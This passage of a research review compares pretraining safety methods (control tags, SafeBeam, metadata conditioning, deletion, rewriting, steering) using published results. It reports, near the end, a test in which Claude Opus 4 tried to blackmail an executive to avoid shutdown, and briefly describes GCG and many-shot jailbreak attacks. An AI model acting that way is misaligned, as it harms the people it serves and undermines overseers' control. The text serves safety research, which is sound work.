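The two models seem to differ in more than the timing of the tag. The 30% model had ordinary pretraining, while the 8% figure matches the full safety package with SafeBeam, including all the rewritten text. It is better to compare each model with the nearest one without tags. Tagging in instruction tuning lowered the rate by nearly a quarter, from 38.8% to about 30%, while tagging in pretraining, together with SafeBeam, lowered it by almost two thirds, from 23.0% to 8.3%. If both tagged models used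 SafeBeam, early tagging still works better, but part of the gap between 30% and 8% comes from the rewritten text and the refusals. The early-tagged model also saw the tag again during instruction tuning, in 10% of the completions from one of the datasets.

### Starting the tags later

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) studied timing with the same data and model size. Each model trained on 600 billion tokens. The researchers introduced the whole safety package at the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never, and until then the model saw only safe text. They ran the series once with tags and once without, and tested the models with both ordinary decoding and SafeBeam, which kept 10 continuations at a time.

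The best time to start the package depended on the decoding method. With SafeBeam, models trained with tags from the beginning were the safest, both before and after harmless fine-tuning. With ordinary decoding, the safest base models were those that started the package after 20% or 60% of pretraining, and those that started at about 20% remained the safest after harmless fine-tuning. Base models trained only on safe text were the least safe under ordinary decoding.

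The models' internal activations, the numbers they compute while reading, help explain the difference. Sam and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell safe from unsafe text using only these activations, and it worked best on models that had tags from the start. Early tags therefore taught the models to distinguish harmful text more sharply, which is the ability SafeBeam relies on. Under ordinary decoding, however, the models that distinguished harmful text best were not the ones that wrote the least of it. The tags mainly improved the models' ability to recognise harmful text, which is separate from avoiding it.

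The evidence on timing has a gap similar to the one in the 2023 experiment, because a model that starts later sees fewer rewritten passages and refusals as well as fewer tags. Sam and colleagues reply that the amount of such data can't be the whole explanation, since safety did not rise steadily with it. They suggest that a model benefits from learning general language first, but they did not test this directly.

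Tagging from the start of pretraining did not give the best protection against every attack, even with SafeBeam. Sam and colleagues used GCG, an algorithm that searches for text that makes a model comply when added to a harmful request. With SafeBeam, models whose tagging began after 20% or 60% of pretraining resisted this attack significantly better than models trained with tags from the start. With ordinary decoding, it made no noticeable difference when tagging began.

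SafeBeam also has a drawback for ordinary users. It sometimes ends an answer because the model has produced the warning token, and the developer then has to substitute a standard refusal. Under SafeBeam, models with early tags refused harmless requests slightly more often, though more of the answers they did give were helpful. General ability did not suffer, with average accuracy on seven standard tests at 37.2% with the safety package from the start and 36.1% with safe text only.

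### Avoidance, or production under the tag?

Neither method has shown that tags teach a model to avoid harmful text even when the prompt contains the bad tag. Evidence from conditional training suggests that the model instead learns to produce harmful text under that tag, which is what the training objective rewards. In the 2023 experiment, models prompted with the bad token tended to write toxic text, although nobody measured how often or compared the models' abilities under the two tokens.

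Without a token in the prompt, a conditionally pretrained model might be no better than an ordinary one. Korbak and colleagues left a random 1% of sentences untagged, so those sentences should be about as toxic as the training data overall. If the model learned from them what untagged text looks like, it would write text about as toxic as the ordinary model does. The score of 0.0011 would then apply only to text generated with the good token. This is a prediction from the training data, since the main published scores for the conditional models come from prompts with the good token.

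A developer who controls the prompt can manage this problem by adding the good token to every request, blocking the bad one, and even deleting it from the vocabulary before release. People who download the model's weights can undo the first two measures, but they would need to find a substitute for a deleted token. The adversarial searches suggest they could find one, because those attackers got worse output in every round without ever having the bad token.

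Maini and colleagues showed that their alarm still worked after a round of fine-tuning on harmless text. In the toxicity task, Korbak and colleagues instead followed 1.6 billion tokens of conditional training with ordinary training and tracked the toxicity score. The ordinary training used the same mix of toxic and non-toxic text as their other models, so this test can't show whether the good token would keep its effect after fine-tuning on harmless text. The experiments also used small models, with 124 million and 1.7 billion weights, and none tested whether a tag can suppress correct but dangerous knowledge, such as how to grow a pathogen.

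## What happens when the tag is missing at use?

A model trained on tagged text can work normally without tags if some of its training text was untagged. But it has to infer from the prompt what kind of text it is continuing, and a short prompt may not contain enough evidence. This matters because the low toxicity scores for conditional training came from prompts that began with the good token, which ordinary users don't type.

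Most of the evidence on missing tags comes from metadata conditioning, which puts a few facts about each training document, such as its web address or topic, before the text. These experiments mainly measured ability, so they are only indirect evidence about harmful output.

### An untagged phase at the end of training

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put each document's web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text for the first 90% of pretraining. They used plain documents for the last 10% so that the model would also work without a domain. They computed the loss only on the document text, because early trials gave slightly worse results when the model also had to predict the domain.

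Gao and colleagues' main model had 1.6 billion weights and trained on 160 billion tokens of filtered web text. With no address in the prompt, it averaged 56.7% on ten tests of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 55.7% for an ordinary model trained on the same amount of text. The ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%, so training with addresses took a third less data to reach the same score. Gains at other sizes were smaller, at 0.2 points for 600 million weights and 0.6 points for both 3 billion and 8 billion. They trained each model only once, but when they repeated the last tenth of ordinary training on three different sets of data, the average varied by only about 0.1 points.

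The untagged phase was essential, because a model that saw an address before every training document averaged only 50.3% when tested without one. On the harder of two sets of science questions, it scored 28.8%, compared with 42.7% for the ordinary model and about 25% for random guessing among four answers. It may have scored poorly more because the format was unfamiliar than because it lacked knowledge, since every training document had started with an address. Mixing the untagged documents in throughout pretraining worked nearly as well as saving them for the end, averaging 56.4%.

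Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *MAPLE*, found no such damage when they measured how well models predict news articles. They trained models on articles with and without a preceding address, country and continent, then tested them with and without these tags. Predictions were best with tags in both training and use, worst with tags in neither, and in between with tags in only one. Training with tags therefore helped even when the tag was missing at use. The result may differ from the 50.3% result because a news article's origin is soon clear from its text, while a quiz question's may not be.

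### Supplying an address

The addresses still had an effect after sixteen billion tokens of untagged text. Gao and colleagues sampled 4,096 texts from each model and scored them with Detoxify, the classifier from the 2023 experiment on conditional training. With only Wikipedia's address as the prompt, their model's toxicity was several times lower than an ordinary model's with no address. Wikipedia's address also made the ordinary model less toxic, but by less. The ordinary model had presumably seen the address in links and citations and learned what sort of text goes with it.

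The address affected question answering too. On a common-sense test, with no worked examples in the prompt, the model scored 54.7% without an address. It scored 60.9% after the address of Fact Monster, a trivia site, and 53.6% after 4chan's. Across four tests, 4chan's address lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 2.9 points. The model's weights were the same in every case, so the address changed how well the model used its knowledge.

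Invented addresses also worked. Gao and colleagues made up a suitable one for each test, such as factquizmaster.com for a test of general knowledge. These addresses raised the model's average score from 56.7% to 57.2%, but the ordinary model's by only 0.1 points.

### Why meaningless addresses also worked

In another run, Gao and colleagues replaced each domain with its own random string of letters and digits. Tested without a tag, this model scored 56.7%, the same as the model trained with real addresses. A random string contains no information about what a site is like, but it still shows which documents come from the same site.

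A joke about Tim Cook, the head of Apple, and a biography of him may both begin with his name. If these two training documents follow different tags, the model can learn that jokes follow one tag and facts the other, whatever the tags look like. Gao and colleagues conclude that tags help mainly by grouping documents, and that their wording matters little. Groups can be too broad, as the average fell to 56.2% when the tag was only the ending of the domain, such as "org". It was 56.6% with short topic labels written by another AI model, so the groups don't have to be websites.

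A tag's wording matters more when someone supplies the tag at use. An invented address can only help if the model recognises words in it, such as "fact" and "quiz". To get Wikipedia-like text from the model trained on random strings, a user would have to know Wikipedia's string. A control token for harmful text resembles one of these strings, because it gets its meaning from the passages that follow it in training. If the grouping is what matters, the model learns the same thing whether the token is called "bad" or "type 2".

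### Short prompts in artificial languages

*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2025) studies missing tags with artificial languages, where the exact type of every sentence is known. A sentence starts as a single symbol. In each of five rounds, rules replace every symbol with two or three new ones, and the symbols left after the fifth round form the sentence. Each round uses one of two sets of rules, so there are $2^5 = 32$ possible grammars. A full tag lists the choices made in all five rounds, and a partial tag lists only the first choice or the first three.

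A smaller version with two rounds shows why the start of a sentence can be ambiguous. Suppose the first round always produces AB or BA. In the second round, one rule set turns A into 00 and B into 10, while the other turns A into 01 and B into 11. A sentence that begins with 0 could come from either rule set, and you need the next digit to tell which. The experiment's sentences had at least 32 symbols and five hidden choices, so identifying the grammar took a longer stretch of text.

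Higuchi and colleagues trained small models with tags on half of the sentences and blank placeholders on the other half. At test time they used only placeholders, gave each model the start of a sentence and had it write the rest. A program then checked whether the whole sentence was grammatical. The table gives the share that passed, by the number of symbols in the prompt:

| Tag in training | 5 symbols | 10 symbols | 25 symbols | 50 symbols |
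|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| First choice | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| First three choices | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| All five choices | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

With a five-symbol prompt, the model trained on full tags never wrote a grammatical sentence, while the model trained without tags wrote one 81% of the time. With a 25-symbol prompt, the two models did equally well, and models trained on partial tags did slightly better than both.

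The researchers also trained simple classifiers to identify the hidden grammar from each model's internal activations. After five symbols, the classifiers did no better than chance on models trained with three or five choices in the tag, but they did much better on the model trained without tags. Most of this gap had disappeared after 50 to 100 symbols.

A model trained without tags has to infer the grammar from each training sentence to predict the next symbol well. When a tag reveals the grammar, the model gets no practice at inferring it. In the Bayesian account given earlier, tags improve the model's predictions for each type of text but weaken its estimate of which type it is reading. Half of the training sentences had no tag, so an unfamiliar format can't be the cause here.

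It is hard to see, though, how one model could succeed 81% of the time and another never, when all the models predicted the next symbol almost equally well without tags at use. Their losses differed by at most 0.0005 at the five positions that Higuchi and colleagues report, whereas giving just 1% of the probability to ungrammatical symbols would raise a model's loss by about 0.01. The classifier results support the explanation, but the score of 0.00 is probably a poor guide to how much worse a real language model would perform without tags.

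### Short prompts with real web text

Prompt length mattered much less in a test on real text. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, trained models with 1.5 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. For one model, they put full web addresses before 90% of the documents and an empty tag before the other 10%, mixing the two throughout training. Given an empty tag and questions without worked examples, this model averaged 46.9% on nine tests, against 46.7% for an ordinary model. Adding five worked examples to the prompt raised its average to 47.8% and left the ordinary model's unchanged. This fits the finding that tag-trained models need a longer prompt, because the examples show what kind of text should follow.

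Fan and colleagues also tried Gao and colleagues' schedule, which ends with untagged text, and found no gain over ordinary pretraining. They used different data and testing software, either of which might explain this result. So the benefit of training with web addresses and then leaving them out seems to depend on the set-up.

Another of their tags was a whole-number score for a page's educational value, which is more like a harm tag than an address is because it is a judgement about the text. With the score missing, the model did somewhat worse than ordinary pretraining, mainly on short prompts. It averaged 45.8% on questions without examples, nearly a point lower, and 46.6% with five examples. It partly recovered when the researchers added the top score to the prompt, which raised accuracy on the common-sense test with five examples from 41.0% to 44.3%.

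### How detailed the tag is and where it goes

*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) used the same data and model size to compare more and less detailed tags, again testing the models with an empty tag. An educational score rounded to one of three levels did not help, but the same score in steps a tenth as large raised the average from 46.7% to 47.3%. After 60 billion tokens, the model trained with detailed scores matched a model given 100 billion tokens of ordinary pretraining. Topic labels from 576 fixed categories also did not help, but labels that an AI model wrote freely for each page did. Combining web addresses with detailed scores sped up early learning but brought no lasting benefit.

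A harm tag with two values is coarser than any tag that helped when placed before the text, so developers have little reason to expect it to improve general ability as addresses did.

Putting tags after the text, where the model learns to predict them, also helped in some cases, reducing the data needed by about 20%. Freely written topics worked best, and three-level quality scores worked better than detailed ones. The researchers suspect that too much of the model's learning went into predicting exact scores. A model trained this way doesn't depend on a tag when it starts writing, so an ordinary prompt isn't missing anything. But a tag in this position doesn't change how the model learns to predict a harmful passage.

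One result suggests that grouping doesn't fully explain why tags help. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues put the same five new tokens before 90% of the documents. Identical tokens can't separate one group of documents from another, yet the average rose to 47.1%. The model's attention to the tokens (how much it drew on them while reading) differed between high-quality documents and the rest, so the model had apparently learned to use the tokens to represent quality.

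### Metadata in a large model

StepFun's *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes metadata conditioning at a much larger scale. The model has 196 billion weights and uses 11 billion of them for each token. StepFun pretrained it on about 17.6 trillion tokens, with a readable line before each training example giving its content type, language, domain and source. For roughly the first 3.8 trillion tokens, the model also learned to predict this line. After that, the loss covered only the text, because StepFun assumed the model had already learned to use the metadata.

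StepFun's training schedule does not end with an untagged phase. The base model's test prompts contain no metadata line, yet the model did about as well as larger open models. Most of those prompts included several worked examples, which may have made up for the missing line. StepFun reports no comparison with a version trained without metadata, so it is unclear whether the metadata helped.

A developer can also have the model predict its own tags. Castillo and colleagues built a model whose signals come from a list of 844 text features, each described in plain language. When nobody sets the signals, the model predicts which features the next stretch of text will have and uses those predictions instead. The predictions add no information beyond the text so far, so an abusive prompt would presumably produce signals for more abuse.

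### What this implies for harm tags

None of these experiments removed a harm tag and measured harmful output, so what follows is an inference. Suppose a tenth of the training text is harmful, and each token of an untagged prompt is 1.2 times as likely in harmful text as in harmless text. With perfect inference, a model would assign a 22% probability that the text is harmful after five tokens, and 91% after 25. With a short prompt, its output depends mostly on how common harmful text was in training. A tag-trained model may do worse than this ideal because its training required less inference about whether untagged text was harmful. It could then continue an innocent opening as abuse, or a hostile one as if it were harmless.

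A longer prompt would help the model infer the type of text more accurately, but would not necessarily make its output safer. Recognising the type of text helps the model answer a quiz, but it also makes the model imitate abuse more faithfully when the prompt is abusive.

A model's behaviour without a tag also depends on which text the developer leaves untagged. Gao and colleagues removed web addresses in the last phase of pretraining but kept using the same kind of web text. Doing the same with harm tags would leave some harmful text untagged. A developer could avoid this by using only clean text in that phase. The model could probably still write harmful text after the bad tag, since web addresses still affected Gao and colleagues' model after 16 billion tokens without them.

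## Is tagging better than deleting or rewriting harmful text?

The best method depends on whether the finished model should have the harmful knowledge at all. Deletion works well for hazardous facts, such as how to alter a virus, because a model has difficulty supplying facts it was never trained on. Deletion works less well against harmful requests, because a model has to recognise them before it can refuse them, and rewriting has given better results there. It is less clear how tagging compares, because no experiment has tested all three methods on the same data.

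### From raw text to moral lessons

Maini and colleagues gave each web document a harm score from 0 (safe) to 5 and pretrained models on five data mixtures. They then instruction-tuned every model and trained it further on harmless mathematics. The mathematics training exposes differences that instruction tuning hides.

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| All the raw text | 38.8% |
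| Only text scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Text scored 0, plus rewritten text scored 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education texts | 20.0% |

Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, rewrote the text using twelve prompts for formats ranging from podcasts to classroom lectures. Its instructions were to keep the facts, explain why the material is sensitive and make every sentence safe to read on its own.

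For text that scored 4 or 5, the researchers instead used conversations in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other politely declines, gives a reason and suggests an alternative if there is one. The moral education texts are articles based on these conversations that explain why the behaviour is wrong.

The additions are cumulative, so their order affects how much each seems to contribute. Rewriting lowered the rate by 10.2 percentage points, refusals by 8.5 and moral education by 5.1, although Maini and colleagues credit moral education with the largest gain. Each addition had fewer successful attacks left to prevent than the one before it, and prevented between a fifth and a quarter of them. If the final rate is really 23.0%, as in their chart, moral education prevented only 8% of the remaining attacks. It might have looked more useful if it had been added before the refusals,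 since both datasets come from the same harmful pages.

Only the step from 43.8% to 33.6% compares deletion with rewriting. A developer could add refusals and moral lessons to filtered or tagged data just as easily. The series apparently contains no tags, and the warning token has only been shown to help when used with SafeBeam, the decoding method built around it.

### Why safe text alone did badly

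Maini and colleagues think the model trained only on safe text did worst because it had not learned how to respond to unsafe material. *Deep Ignorance* tested attacks on one of their filtered models and its unfiltered counterpart. The filtered model was slightly harder to corrupt by fine-tuning on 3,900 harmful examples, but much easier to corrupt with a prompt that began with examples of an assistant obeying harmful requests.

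Image generators show a similar weakness. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), a model trained without any images classed as unsafe still produced unsafe pictures 16.6% of the time. Fine-tuning on only safe images raised this rate by 8.7 points to 25.3%, while the rate for models that had seen some unsafe images rose by 4.4 to 6.0 points. The larger increase doesn't mean the first model ended up the least safe.

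Deletion looks better when researchers measure what a model learns from text instead of how it handles requests. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) compares deletion and rewriting in small models, using a corpus in which 3.39% of sentences were toxic or hateful. Deleting those sentences significantly reduced the models' social bias and slightly harmed their performance. Having a larger model rewrite them slightly improved performance but reduced bias surprisingly little, possibly because the rewritten sentences carried the larger model's own biases. As a control, deleting the same number of harmless sentences harmed performance equally but reduced bias less, so removing toxic text reduced bias beyond the effect of having less text.

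Rewriting can still reduce toxicity substantially. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) rewrote only the toxic stretches of a corpus, and the probability of toxic output from GPT2-XL fell from 0.42 to 0.18. Rewriting seems to make even very abusive sources usable. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) rewrote 100,000 pairs of 4chan messages, and the results scored as less toxic than conversations the same model wrote from scratch. That test measured only the toxicity of the text, not of a model trained on it.

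### Toxic text that makes toxicity easier to remove

Li and colleagues deliberately added toxic text instead of deleting it. They expected that a model trained on more toxic text would represent toxicity more distinctly, making it easier to suppress later.

A language model represents many concepts as directions in its internal activations. It has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept $i$ as

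$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

where each $v$ is a direction of length 1. A value of 0 means that the direction is at right angles to all the others, and a value of 1 means that it lies along the same line as another concept. If toxicity is highly entangled with, say, informal speech, suppressing one also suppresses the other. The researchers trained a tiny model with four dimensions on 12 kinds of sequence and made some of them rare. As they added more of the rare sequences, the entanglement of those sequences dropped sharply towards the average for the rest.

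They then trained models with about a billion weights on a fixed amount of clean web text, plus enough 4chan posts to make up between 0% and 25% of the total. To suppress toxicity, they used steering, which shifts activations away from the toxic direction as the model generates text. The table shows toxicity from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts, and the loss on ordinary web text, where lower is better.

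| Model | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean text, weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean text, strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| Tagged with a toxicity score | 22.0 | 28.3 | 2.71 |
| Tagged in words | 19.0 | 30.1 | 2.73 |
| 10% 4chan | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan, weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan, strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

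Without steering, the 4chan model was the most toxic in the table. With weak steering, it was less toxic than either tagged model and better at predicting ordinary text. Strong steering nearly eliminated toxicity on ToxiGen, but it raised the loss enough to make the model almost twice as uncertain about each next token.

Each test prompt for the tagged models began with the equivalent of a good tag, either "toxicity: 0" or "This is a non-toxic post:". This roughly halved toxicity on ToxiGen in both cases but made little difference on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of unfinished sentences chosen because they draw out toxic endings. These results don't fairly compare tagging with steering, though. Li and colleagues don't say in their main text whether the tagged models were trained on the 4chan posts, and a clean corpus contains little for tags to mark. They also didn't steer the tagged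 models. Tags might make steering work better, since Sam and colleagues found that models trained with tags from the start separated safe and unsafe text more clearly in their activations.

Steered models became less toxic as the share of 4chan posts rose to about 10%, and more toxic beyond that, though they stayed less toxic than the steered model trained without 4chan. Li and colleagues saw the same pattern with preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. Toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts was 29.7 with no 4chan posts, 13.0 with 10% and 16.0 with 20%. With ordinary fine-tuning on good examples, adding 10% 4chan lowered toxicity much less, from 28.0 to 25.8.

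They also tested both models on 200 harmful requests, with attack text tailored to each model. Under strong steering, attacks succeeded 46% of the time on the clean model and 38.5% on the 4chan model, a difference of 15 requests that could be due to chance. Without steering, attacks succeeded at least 80% of the time on both models, so the toxic data alone offered no protection.

### Removing hazardous knowledge

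Deletion has worked best on factual subjects. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve knowledge of related subjects such as biology. They compared deleting whole documents with filtering individual tokens, which can remove a sentence about a disease from a news report and keep the rest.

They filtered tokens in two ways, neither of which trained the model to predict the medical tokens. One left those tokens in place as context, and the other replaced each of them with a "hidden" marker. This marker is a kind of tag without the tagged content, since it shows that something is missing but not what it was.

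In the largest models tested, with 1.8 billion weights, replacing medical tokens left a model no better at predicting medical text than an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Deleting medical documents had a smaller effect, equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the computing power. Models trained on filtered data scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no substantial loss in other subjects. For the same reduction in medical performance, token filtering reduced biology performance less than document filtering did.

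*Deep Ignorance* filtered text related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. Its stronger filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. On questions that other models couldn't guess from the answer options alone, accuracy fell from 43.2% to 34.7%, where chance is 25%. The filtered models resisted up to 300 million tokens of fine-tuning on text about biological threats.

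Glarou and Jaggi (2026) found much smaller amounts in *DETER*. They deleted medical documents from the training data of a model with a billion weights, then fine-tuned it on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model. This took only about 100,000 tokens, and 2.16 times as many with token filtering. Much of the difference from *Deep Ignorance* probably comes from the tests. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their style and vocabulary, but it needs specific facts to answer questions.

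After every 50 ordinary training steps, Glarou and Jaggi also took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the deleted text. Like unlikelihood training, this uses unwanted text as an example of what not to write. It raised the fine-tuning needed to about 2.1 million tokens, 20 times as much as with deletion alone but still about a ten-thousandth of the pretraining data. The model also became somewhat worse at biology questions.

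### Why facts and behaviour respond differently

*Deep Ignorance* suggests that precise facts come from a small share of documents, so deleting those documents leaves a gap in the model's knowledge. Being rude or obeying a harmful request takes no precise knowledge, and a model can piece together an insult from words it learned elsewhere. The paper calls this explanation speculative, but it fits the evidence that deletion worked in biology and failed against harmful requests.

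Rathi and Radford's refusal experiment adds some support. They trained chat models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model with hidden medical tokens refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of other requests. They attribute this to medical terms being unfamiliar to the model and therefore easy to pick out, whereas toxic sentences consist mostly of familiar words. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

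However, the filtered models had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. Deletion therefore works better for refusing a whole topic than for explaining how vaccines work while refusing to help with weapons. The argument for tagging is that, to do both, a model has to keep the knowledge and learn to separate the harmful parts from the harmless ones.

Rewriting works poorly for hazardous facts, because a version that keeps the facts also keeps the hazard. *Deep Ignorance* tested replacing the facts with false ones, but found no compelling evidence that this worked better than deletion, and the false facts often raised scores on the test questions. Even with deletion, the filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt.

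A label can also control training without appearing in the text. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) used labels to decide which of a model's weights learned from each document. Text on virology, for example, always trained a small separate module and only sometimes the shared weights. Switching the module off gave results close to those of deleting the virology text, and the module could stay on for trusted users. When only some of the hazardous text had labels, this method removed the hazardous knowledge far better than filtering did.

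### Comparisons on equal data

The fairest test of tagging against deletion is still the 2023 experiment by Korbak and colleagues, who used the same number of training tokens for every method. Tagging and deletion gave similar results. The experiment didn't include rewriting, and its models were very small.

Larger experiments leave out at least one of the methods or give them unequal data. Maini and colleagues report no model trained with tags but without the rewritten text. Li and colleagues trained their 4chan models on up to 25.7 billion tokens and their clean model on 20.1 billion, so some of the benefit might come from the extra text. Adding the same amount of harmless forum posts to the clean model's data would have tested this. For hazardous knowledge, neither Rathi and Radford nor the *Deep Ignorance* researchers trained a model on the same corpus with the dangerous passages tagged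 instead of removed.

Even with equal token counts, rewriting has an advantage unrelated to harm. The model that rewrote Maini and colleagues' data was almost five times the size of the models trained on it, so the new text may have been better written and more informative. Sam and colleagues credit this kind of synthetic text for the slightly higher general ability of models trained on more of it. For a fair comparison, the same model would also rewrite an equal amount of harmless text for the tagged and filtered versions.

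## Do written warnings stop models from learning what they warn against?

In a small experiment by Enkhbayar, written warnings did not stop a model from learning to write insecure code. After fine-tuning on insecure code under comments such as "DO NOT USE", the model wrote insecure code almost as often as a model trained on such code without warnings. But it also printed the warning every time, which makes the result harder to interpret.

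The training objective applies to the code after a warning just as it does to text after a control token, even if developers hope the model will use what it already knows about words like "insecure" and treat the passage as an example of what to avoid. At best, the model might learn to produce such code only where a warning appears.

### Insecure code with and without a warning

Enkhbayar fine-tuned five copies of Llama-3.2-3B, an open model from Meta with 3 billion weights, each on a different dataset. Four datasets mixed secure code with insecure code or with text about insecure code, and the fifth contained only secure code. Enkhbayar then asked each model for ordinary code that handles database queries, files or logins, where security flaws are common, and counted how many answers contained the insecure patterns.

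| Training data | Answers with insecure code | Answers with warning text |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 16.7% | 0% |
| Insecure code presented as correct | 83.3% | 0% |
| Insecure code wrapped in warnings | 76.7% | 100% |
| Prose about the flaws, without code | 33.3% | 12% |
| Passing mentions in fiction or news | 23.3% | 0% |
| Secure code only | 10.0% | 0% |

Enkhbayar concludes that a language model learns what text tends to follow a context, not why that text is there, so developers should expect "negative examples" to work as positive ones.

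### What 30 answers can show

The paper's main text gives no sample size, but the six rates of insecure code match 5, 25, 23, 10, 7 and 3 answers out of 30. No smaller sample fits all six, though a multiple such as 60 would. The 12% in the last column doesn't fit 30 answers, so the sample size remains a guess.

If there were 30 answers per model, the warnings led to only two fewer insecure answers. Enkhbayar calls the two rates statistically indistinguishable, and Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.75. But this doesn't show that the warnings had no effect. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 14 points in favour of no warning to 27 points in favour of the warning, so the warnings could have prevented nearly a third of the insecure code or slightly increased it.

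The comparison with the original model gives much stronger evidence. Insecure answers rose from 5 to 23 out of 30, an increase with a confidence interval of roughly 40 to 80 percentage points, so the warnings did not prevent most of the learning.

Prose about security flaws may also teach models to write them, but the evidence is weak. Insecure answers rose only from 5 to 10, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in almost a quarter of such experiments. The evidence is stronger that prose taught the model much less than code under a warning, which led to 23 insecure answers. A developer whose training data includes a security manual would probably gain more from removing the code samples than from adding warnings to them.

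### The model learned to write the warning too

The test requests contained no warning, so the model supplied it. In the toxicity experiments described earlier, Korbak and colleagues prevented their model from writing the bad token, but Enkhbayar's model was free to write "DO NOT USE" and then continue in the usual way. Its rate of insecure code has two parts:

$$p(\text{insecure}) = p(\text{warning})\,p(\text{insecure} \mid \text{warning}) + p(\text{no warning})\,p(\text{insecure} \mid \text{no warning})$$

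All these probabilities are for an ordinary request. The model wrote a warning every time, so the first term accounts for the whole 76.7%, and the rate without a warning is unknown.

That missing number would show whether the warning did anything useful. To measure it, an experimenter could leave the warning out of the loss, so that the model never learned to write it, or block the warning's opening words when the model answers. If the rate of insecure code then fell to around 17%, the warning would have worked like a control token, and the model would have produced insecure code only when the warning was present. If the rate stayed near 77%, the model would have learned the code regardless of the warning, which is the imitation that Enkhbayar describes.

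A model that prints insecure code under a warning has copied a pattern that includes the warning. This is somewhat less dangerous than presenting insecure code as correct, at least when a programmer reads the answer before using it. The warning would not protect an automated tool that runs the code. It was also an unreliable sign of insecure code. Assuming there were 30 answers, seven carried the warning but contained none of the insecure patterns, so the model had apparently learned to open its answers with the warning whether or not the code was insecure.

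### Describing a flaw and committing it

Enkhbayar looked for the cause inside a different model, Google's Gemma-2-2B, using a sparse autoencoder. This tool breaks a model's activations down into thousands of features, each ideally corresponding to one recognisable concept. One feature, associated with code execution, had an activation of 150 to 180 when the model wrote insecure code, with or without a warning, and below 20 when it wrote secure code. Enkhbayar also trained a simple classifier to detect insecure code from the activations. Although its training examples contained no warnings, it detected insecure code under warnings with complete confidence.

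Enkhbayar's explanation is that the model uses the same features to describe a flaw and to commit it, so training on one also trains the other. The measurements don't establish this, because both sets of examples contained insecure code, and a feature that responds to such code should respond to it with or without a warning. A model without any shared features could hardly understand what the warning was about. The explanation requires either that nothing else in the model represents the warning or that whatever does has no effect on what the model writes, and Enkhbayar measured neither. A better test would compare insecure code with prose about it, and would measure the features and the behaviour in the same model.

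Experiments that turned off some of the features give the explanation some support. Setting four of them to zero while the model wrote its answers left the rate of insecure code at 88%. Holding them at zero during fine-tuning reduced it to 0%, with a modest loss of programming ability. The features, or something closely tied to them, therefore seem to affect how the model learns to write insecure code.

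Enkhbayar also tried 15 system prompts (standing instructions placed before the user's request). Telling the model to be secure, to act as a security expert or to reason about security first had no effect. Telling it that its training might be compromised reduced insecure code to 0%. Enkhbayar considers this impractical because a developer would have to know about the problem already and the model might start refusing too many requests. Still, the model could evidently write secure code when given the right instruction. Telling the model that security doesn't matter raised the rate of insecure code from 7% to 20%. That 7% starting rate is hard to reconcile with the 76.7% in the main experiment.

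All of these results come from briefly fine-tuning models with at most 3 billion weights, and they cover only one kind of harm. They also concern only the code itself, not the models' wider behaviour. A stated purpose, such as a teacher's request for insecure code to show a class, might change that behaviour even if the model learns the same code.

### Writing about AI that misbehaves

Much text discusses bad behaviour without recommending it or labelling it "do not use". For example, researchers describe deceptive AI in order to prevent it, and novelists describe it to frighten readers. Alex Turner (2025), in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*, argued that such text could help bring about what it describes. A model that has learned to predict blog posts saying that powerful AI will have bad goals may become more likely to adopt such goals.

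When a developer tells a base model that it is an AI assistant, the model has to predict what such an assistant would do, and it can draw on everything in its training data about how AI systems behave. A sentence written to warn people that AI will deceive them is therefore also evidence, for the model, that an AI assistant would be deceptive.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) reports a possible case. In a test by Anthropic, Claude's developer, Claude Opus 4 monitored an invented company's email, learned that an executive who was about to shut it down was having an affair, and tried to blackmail him. Anthropic attributes this behaviour to fiction about evil machines. But human blackmailers are common in fiction too, and the only way to separate the two influences is to train models with and without the stories about evil machines.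 In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, described self-fulfilling misalignment as still "pretty hypothetical".

### Training with more or less text about AI

Tice and colleagues ran the controlled version of this experiment. They trained one model on ordinary web text, one on the same text with discussion of AI removed, and others with invented documents added. Some of these documents described AI systems taking a misaligned action, and others described AI systems behaving well in similar situations. Each test scenario the documents covered had roughly 2,800 of each kind, written as research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts, science fiction and plot summaries.

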